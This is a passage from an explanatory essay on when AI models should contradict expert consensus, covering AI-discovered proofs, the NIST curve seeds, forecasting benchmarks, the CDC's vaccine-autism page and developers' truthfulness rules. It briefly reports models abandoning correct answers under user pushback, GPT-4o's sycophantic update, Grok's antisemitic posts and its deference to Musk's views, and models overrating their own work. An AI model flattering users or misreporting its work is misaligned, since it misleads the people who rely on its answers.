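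These rates are invented, and a real model's rates depend on what led it to disagree with the experts. In the UNESCO–UCL test, models gave up about a third of their correct climate answers when a user objected. If a model did the same in the field where experts are right 98% of the time, and also gave up every consensus claim that was wrong, there would be only a 6% chance that the experts were wrong about a claim it gave up. Even when the experts are wrong, the model's alternative may be wrong too.

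Passing a check can be much stronger evidence for a model's dissent than the model's good record. Suppose a dissent has a 25% chance of being correct, and a check confirms 95% of correct dissents and 5% of mistaken ones. A dissent that passes the check then has an 86% chance of being correct. If the check is nearly infallible, the model's record hardly matters.

### Proofs

In October 2026 a proof overturned two standard assumptions of computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which had taken about *n*³ steps. Decades of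 work had produced only slight improvements, so researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponents. The exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

Nobody had proved the old assumptions about 3SUM and APSP. The evidence for them was that many able people had failed to find a faster method, often while working on other problems. Researchers had shown that a much faster algorithm for any of a long list of problems would also speed up 3SUM or APSP, so each failure to find one seemed to support the assumptions. But the failures were not independent, because everyone lacked the same technique.

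The algorithm has three main steps:

1. Known methods convert both problems into a question about multiplying two long, thin matrices, of sizes *N* × *D* and *D* × *N*. The full product has *N*² entries, but the question needs only about *N*²/√*D* of them.
2. Calculating those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and calculating the whole product takes at least *N*². The algorithm starts from a method for the whole product that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the work into a branching tree of small multiplications.
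3. It then skips every branch that contributes to none of the needed entries. Many of the needed entries share branches, so the total falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

The main ingredients were more than 40 years old, and the experts had come close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried without success to prune other multiplication methods in this way.

The experts' mistake was narrow. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous. The links between problems also still hold, which is why one discovery sped up so many problems at once. For other problems, the refutation removed a reason to believe that no faster method exists, but it did not show that one does. For example, researchers had thought that finding three points on a line among *n* points must take about *n*² steps, because a faster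 method would also have solved 3SUM faster. That argument no longer holds, but nobody has found a faster method.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), by another author, soon gave a shorter proof.

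Readers can accept the result without trusting Claude, because the main theorems also have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Readers still have to confirm that the formal theorems match those in the paper, but that is much easier than checking the whole argument.

Lean also catches slips that are easy to miss in prose. Formalising *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), a follow-up paper, exposed three errors in a draft: one in a factor of 2 and two in conditions on small cases. Asking a second model to read a proof is a weaker check. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is based on proofs that AI systems found, and OpenAI's Codex audited it four times. Three of the audits found errors, so audits are worth running, but the last one may have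 missed some.

Later in October, a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted. It concerns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with *n*. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites three refutations, one by OpenAI, one by Claude and a more elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

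Wired exaggerated when it called decades of research "irrelevant" in its headline on the news, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows. The new algorithms replace *n* in the exponent with roughly *n* log log *n*/√log *n*, which grows only slightly more slowly. They are consistent with an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, and many results that researchers had based on the refuted hypothesis follow from the older one in only slightly weaker form. But the older hypothesis is also unproved, and the paper discusses what could replace it if it fails too.

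These successes were selected from many attempts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten. Most of the problems were open questions, with no consensus for the model to contradict.

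OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Three in 722 can't be taken as the error rate, because mathematicians could not have read that many manuscripts in a day. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. The other 400 or so depend on human readers to find errors.

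### Results that others can reproduce

Sometimes anyone can test a historical claim, even though it can't be proved mathematically. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Each curve depends on a "seed", a 160-bit number, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

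Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier story of where the curves' seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, was said to have scrambled a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. Specialists searched for the phrase, and someone predicted on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) that nobody serious would worry about the seeds once the phrase was found.

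The phrase did not exist. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the story, and that Claude took less than half an hour. Claude concluded that a program had fed the time on a computer's clock into an ordinary random number generator, then tried each run of 20 bytes as a seed until one gave a valid curve.

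Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this by writing a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). Starting the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 produces the seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, on the 1,842nd try.

The match could not realistically be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the longest search among the published curves took about 7,000 tries, so there are roughly 2³⁹ candidates. If the seed had come from a scrambled phrase, the chance that any of them would match all 160 bits would be about 1 in 2¹²¹. The method also reproduces the other curves' seeds.

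The reproduction does not confirm every part of the story. About half of the seeds that pass the known tests never became published curves, and Valsorda has no good explanation for that. A bug in the 1997 software is one possibility.

Claude's answer overturned one expert belief and strengthened another. Many people believed the joke-phrase story, but it rested on recollections, so its popularity added little evidence. Most cryptographers also believed that the curves were safe, and decades of failed attacks supported that belief. The new finding supports it too, because the best-known theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, but picking a convenient clock time would have given the agency barely 30.

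Attacks on codes can also be checked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses this attack, and another on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). The reviewers had failed to find the HAWK attack, much as researchers had failed to find a faster method for 3SUM, but they had never proved that HAWK was secure.

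### Track records

When a particular answer can't be checked, the next best guide is a record of answers to similar questions. The record has to come from questions that can be settled without expert opinion, because if experts write the answer key, a model that correctly disagrees with them is marked wrong.

Experimental results provide one way to compare models with experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced BrainBench, which pairs the real summary of a neuroscience study with a copy that has altered results. Models chose the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

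If a model and a neuroscientist with these scores chose different versions, and their errors were independent, the model would be right in about 71% of the disagreements. But a consensus involves many experts, and the majority of fifteen such neuroscientists, if their errors were independent, would be right 85% of the time, more often than the model.

BrainBench also rewards predicting the result a study reported, whether or not that result is true. Tyner and colleagues repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences and replicated only about half of the findings. A model that has learned what journals tend to publish could score well by predicting results that later fail to replicate.

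Forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome shows which was more accurate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and the models were given summaries of the news up to that point. On the main set of questions, the best model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better), while always answering 50% would score 0.25. An earlier study found a score of 0.149 for a crowd of human forecasters, but on different questions. A group of forecasters with strong records clearly beat the models.

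All 12 models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest. Lu projected, by extending a straight line, that models would match the best forecasters before May 2027. The more durable finding is that a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will do in a particular use. For example, o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer, scored 0.139 overall, almost as good as o3, but 0.282 on economics, which is worse than always answering 50%. o3's own score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 when Lu asked it to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the question, instead of asking directly for a probability.

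### Where no quick check exists

Medicine, history and policy seldom offer such tests. A new trial to check a model's claim that a recommended drug does not work could take years. Historians cannot rerun a war to see what caused it, and governments rarely try two policies under the same conditions. Policy disputes may also be partly about values, which no test result could settle.

Petr Špecián argues that models should get a fair test against human experts. Experts have biases and conflicts of interest, and many people cannot consult one. Models are easy to access and keep improving. He accepts that complaints about their inconsistency are often justified for now, but thinks they distract from the need to experiment with models and with the institutions around them.

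The argument is right that someone who can't see a specialist for six months should compare the model with no advice, or with a hurried general practitioner, rather than with an ideal doctor. It gives less support for trusting a model that contradicts a whole field. A financial interest may distort one surgeon's advice, but experts with different interests can correct one another. A model also learns from what experts publish, so it may share their biases.

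UNSW BusinessThink's *Why do we trust failing humans more than we trust flawless AI?* describes an experiment that seems to support Špecián's view. Doctors diagnosing test cases scored 73% without GPT-4 and 77% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 88%. The article concludes that the doctors did not change their opinions. They may also have used GPT-4 badly, for instance by asking it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Either way, they would apparently have scored higher by deferring to it. But medical consensus supplied the correct answers, so the experiment compares GPT-4 with individual doctors, not with that consensus.

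The main objection to Špecián's optimism is that models' success on questions with checkable answers may not carry over to other questions. Developers can train a model directly on correct proofs and working programs, but not on correct judgements about the causes of a war. And if models reach their judgements differently from people, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue, a model could agree with experts on familiar questions but disagree on new ones for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

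Checking also makes a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model disputes 100 consensus claims in mathematics and 100 in medicine, and is right about 25 in each field. In mathematics, proof-checking catches the 75 mistakes, so the public hears only about the 25 successes. In medicine, all 100 of the model's objections reach patients. A patient who had heard only about the successes in mathematics would trust the medical objections far too much, since 75 of them are wrong.

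In a test from November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This suggests that models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably on open-ended research.

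Epoch's graders judged a small set of tasks by Epoch's own standard, and a model can fall short of that standard and still be useful. But the models tended to rank their own output above better human work, so a model's confidence that it has outdone the experts is poor evidence that it has.

Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, a patient has no reason to dismiss a model's disagreement with experts merely because it comes from a machine. The patient would still need to know how often models are right in such cases.

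A reader can often get further by looking for a part of the model's argument that can be checked. Suppose a model's answer is that a drug is useless because the review supporting it included a retracted trial. Anyone can look up the retraction, and a statistician can recalculate the result without that trial in an afternoon. If the benefit disappears, the recalculation is the reason to doubt the experts, and the model's track record no longer matters much. If the answer is only that the evidence seems weak overall, the reader has only the model's track record to go on. Historians can likewise check whether a document cited in a model's answer exists and supports the claim.

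Until someone has checked, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. A 25% chance that the experts are wrong is easily enough to justify asking a doctor about the retracted trial, since asking takes little effort. It justifies stopping the drug only if taking a useless drug would do more than three times as much harm as giving up one that works. For a heart drug with mild side effects, the patient should keep taking it and ask the doctor.

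## Whose standard of truth should a model follow?

A developer has to decide in advance how a model will answer everyone who asks, whereas a patient can weigh each disagreement between the model and the experts separately. Most proposals draw on three standards: deferring to expert consensus, following the evidence even when official bodies disagree, and presenting the range of serious views so the user can judge.

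### The case for each standard

Deferring to expert consensus makes sense for a model that is usually wrong when it contradicts a whole field. In the earlier example, the field's consensus is right 98% of the time, and the model disputes 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are wrong. If the model always deferred, it would repeat all 200, an error rate of 2%. If it always followed its own judgement, it would accept 40 of the wrong claims and reject 490 right ones, an error rate of 5.3%, even if it replaced every wrong claim it disputed with the correct one.

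In general, if the consensus is right with probability *c* and the model disputes a share *d* of the wrong claims, its own judgement does better only when the share of right claims it disputes is below

*d*(1 − *c*)/*c*

which is about 1.6% in this example. A model whose proofs a computer checks can easily meet that condition, but a model that judges nutrition studies may not. Deference also makes a model easier to audit, because anyone can compare its answers with published reviews.

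The main argument for following the evidence is that a model that always defers to experts can never correct them. Its agreement also adds no evidence that they are right, just as the followers in Goldman's example add none by believing whatever their guru says. But following the evidence requires a model to judge it well, and users who can't check the reasoning can't tell justified dissent from a mistake.

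John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for hearing the other side. A rejected opinion may be true, or partly true, and people who never hear objections to a true opinion do not understand the grounds for it. The argument is stronger for a model that talks to millions of people, since any slant in its answers affects all of them. However, someone must decide which views are serious, either by counting the experts who hold them or by assessing the evidence, so the third standard depends on one of the other two.

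The table applies the standards to a settled question, a contested one, and one on which a government agency departed from most specialists.

| Question | Defer to experts | Follow the evidence | Present serious views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Yes | Yes | Yes, since no rival view has serious support |
| Do higher minimum wages cost low-skilled workers jobs? | No consensus to follow | Depends on which studies the model trusts | Gives the main positions and their support |
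| Do vaccines cause autism? | No, if the experts are the specialists | Large studies have found no link | Depends on whether an agency's position counts as serious |

The standards agree on the settled question, but on the minimum wage, presenting the range of views works best. In 2013 the University of Chicago's forum asked its economists whether raising the US federal minimum to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. A model that followed the evidence to a single answer would have to choose between research methods that economists dispute. A model could still give its own assessment, as long as it also described the split.

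### When an agency departs from the specialists

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that research showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced that text with a statement that the evidence does not justify saying vaccines don't cause autism, because research has not ruled out that vaccines given to infants play a causal role. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025) quotes both versions. The CDC also accused health authorities on the page of ignoring studies that support a link (Rudy, *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy*, 2025).

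Specialists objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the new text false and cited research since 1998 by independent teams in seven countries, according to Patient Care Online (2025). The Autism Science Foundation said it was "appalled", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the CDC, defended the wording and said the department had begun a comprehensive assessment of autism's causes.

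The department's argument sets a standard that no study could meet, because a study can show that any effect is small but not that it is exactly zero. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Hviid and colleagues found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%. If this evidence does not justify denying a link, hardly any claim that something is harmless would count as evidence-based.

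A narrower version of the argument is more reasonable, because researchers have studied that vaccine, which Danish children receive at 15 months, much more than the vaccines that babies receive earlier. But there is evidence about the earlier vaccines too. In 2025 Andersson and colleagues studied 1.2 million Danish children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines, by the age of two. These studies are observational, so an accurate answer is that large studies have consistently found no link, not that science has proved a link impossible.

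The case shows that deferring to experts is different from deferring to official bodies. A model that followed the agency would have changed its answer overnight, even though no new study had appeared. This could happen even if no developer intended it, because retrieval may rank government pages highly, and the models in Schuster's tests preferred information from governments.

A model that presents the range of views should mention the CDC's position, since a parent may come across it. But it should report the position as what the agency says rather than as one side of an evenly split scientific debate, because otherwise a government could create false balance in the model's answers by editing a web page.

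The official position also kept changing. In July, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the CDC had changed the page again, but that it still called the claim not evidence-based. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link. President Trump had nevertheless ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism.

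### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, models should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally give context without taking a stance, except on matters such as slavery and genocide. Where no valid opposing view exists, they should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

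On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But how widely a view is accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it. In the earlier example of disc surgery, nine in ten surgeons might believe in a long-term benefit that is supported by only one weak trial. It is unclear from the passage how much attention the surgeons' view should get.

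Much of this is only a default. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. For example, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model can instruct it to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Explicit instructions can also override the rule against misleading people, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI does not let outside parties introduce biases that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

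Anthropic comes closer to the second standard. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, says Claude's confidence should match the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and it treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest. When a question lacks an empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. Businesses may give Claude a different name and persona, but may not have it deceive users with false information.

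On vaccines and autism, both documents favour the same answer because the specialists and the evidence agree. The answers could differ if Claude or ChatGPT found a fault in a claim that nearly all specialists accept. OpenAI's rule gives weight to the claim's acceptance, while Anthropic's tells Claude to state its disagreement if it has a good reason. Neither rule explains how a model can tell whether its reason is good enough.

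Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises Anthropic for giving Claude a professional's discretion without a professional's accountability, such as a licence that it could lose. Askell and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want people to trust AI only when that trust is warranted, and they restrict Claude's actions far more than its statements. For instance, Claude should normally raise a concern rather than intervene on its own. This limits the harm Claude can do by acting on a mistaken belief, but it doesn't protect a patient who acts on what Claude mistakenly tells them. The criticism is therefore strongest where users can't easily check Claude's reasons.

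A model may also fail to meet a written standard. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited this.

xAI's standard is the least specific. Elon Musk has described the company's aim as a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which sounds like the second standard but does not say how a model should recognise the truth. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. Later that month users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then told the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

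These incidents do not show that the aim is wrong. A model could seek the truth by weighing sources carefully, and it is sometimes right to contradict respectable opinion. But the same phrase can describe a model that follows good evidence and one that follows its owner's views, so outsiders need a more precise rule to judge whether xAI has succeeded.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Grok writes. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

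Wikipedia's editors follow rules that combine the first and third standards. They may include a claim only if a reliable published source supports it, and they must cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in such sources. For medical claims, they prefer systematic reviews and professional guidelines to single studies. They may not add their own analysis. This keeps out many crank theories, but it also means that Wikipedia will repeat experts' errors until a reliable source publishes a correction, even if an editor discovers the mistake sooner.

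Triedman and Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but its articles were longer. It also cited many more websites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed most from their Wikipedia versions.

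Wikipedia's own source ratings are a partisan standard for judging a rival. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticises it, argues that its editors exclude too many conservative outlets and should abolish their source blacklists. An encyclopaedia may also have good reason to cite Stormfront in an article about Stormfront. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same pattern with quality ratings from outside scholars, so Wikipedia's preferences do not explain all of it. Their comparison measures sources, and showing how often each encyclopaedia is wrong would require checking a sample of individual claims.

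Grokipedia's errors can reach people who never visit it. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in several answers. If a user checks Grok's answer against ChatGPT, the two might agree because both relied on an article that Grok wrote.

### Standards against negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that society should hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, enforced by institutions. They distinguished truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means stating only what the system believes. Truthfulness is easier to enforce because judges can check a statement against the facts without determining what the system believes, which researchers cannot yet do reliably by probing its internal states.

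"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", since no system can avoid every falsehood. These are false statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. For example, a medical chatbot would be negligent if it presented a retracted trial as sound when a simple search would have found the retraction. If it had repeated the same finding before anyone had reason to doubt it, it would have been wrong but not negligent. The standard becomes stricter as AI improves, because better systems can recognise more of their mistakes.

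Evans and colleagues describe one kind of institution that would test and certify systems before release, and another that would judge disputed statements afterwards. People cannot easily check most of what a model tells them, so certification could give them a reason to trust it. Penalties would give developers a reason to invest in accuracy. A judgement about one statement could also lead the developer to correct it for every user.

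Evans and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls these institutions could use them for censorship or propaganda. For example, if the CDC had judged statements about vaccines in late 2025, it could have ruled that "vaccines do not cause autism" was negligent, and developers would have had to weaken an accurate answer. A body of paediatricians would have ruled the other way, but it could have suppressed a dissenter who turned out to be right on some other question.

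Some officials have tried to treat a disputed judgement as a false statement. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be deceptive business practices. But a ranking of presidents depends on which actions count and how much, so no authority could establish the correct order as a fact.

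Several safeguards would reduce the risk. Judges could rule only on precise claims with overwhelming evidence, publish their reasons and allow appeals. Independent certifiers could compete, so that no single body controlled every model. Models could still be allowed to report that someone holds a view, and to dissent if they labelled it as dissent. These limits would leave many misleading answers unpunished, but a narrow standard could still cover answers that rely on invented court cases or retracted trials.

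### What governments require

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful. The models must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

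The order's supporters can point to real failures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders and other historical figures with the wrong race, and Google suspended the feature. The order also cites a model whose output rejected misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes nearly the same question and requires the model to answer that misgendering would be acceptable.

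Critics argue that the order itself is not neutral. Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to resist it and warned of political pressure on their models' output. The order's list of objectionable ideas includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly empirical subjects. A model that accurately reported a study of hiring discrimination might satisfy the order's principle on truth and still draw a complaint under its principle on neutrality.

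The clause on uncertainty reflects good scientific practice, but its effect depends on which information counts as reliable, which the order does not define. An agency that treated the CDC's revised page as reliable could conclude that the information about vaccines and autism was contradictory and expect a model to express doubt, while one that relied on the published studies would expect a plain answer.

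Procurement guidance issued in December 2025 made the order less intrusive than it could have been. The White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and update their procurement policies by March 2026. The guidance mainly required companies to supply documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and to give users a way to report bad answers. It did not create a body to rule on individual statements. But a company can lose its contract if its model breaks the principles, which may make the company cautious on any subject that officials care about. Companies often sell much the same model to everyone, so that caution could affect the public too.

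China's rules apply more broadly because they cover services offered to the public. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft had required the content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". When accuracy and those values conflict, as they do over the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a Chinese model usually declines to answer or gives the official account.

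The European Union has no general rule that a chatbot must be truthful. Its AI Act requires suitable accuracy from high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and its data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint under the data protection law because ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his sons. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found that existing European duties were limited and proposed a broader one for developers, aimed at "careless speech" that is subtly wrong or one-sided. This duty would cover more of the errors that mislead people, but a regulator would find it much harder to decide whether an answer about economics was one-sided than whether ChatGPT's claim about the Norwegian man was false.
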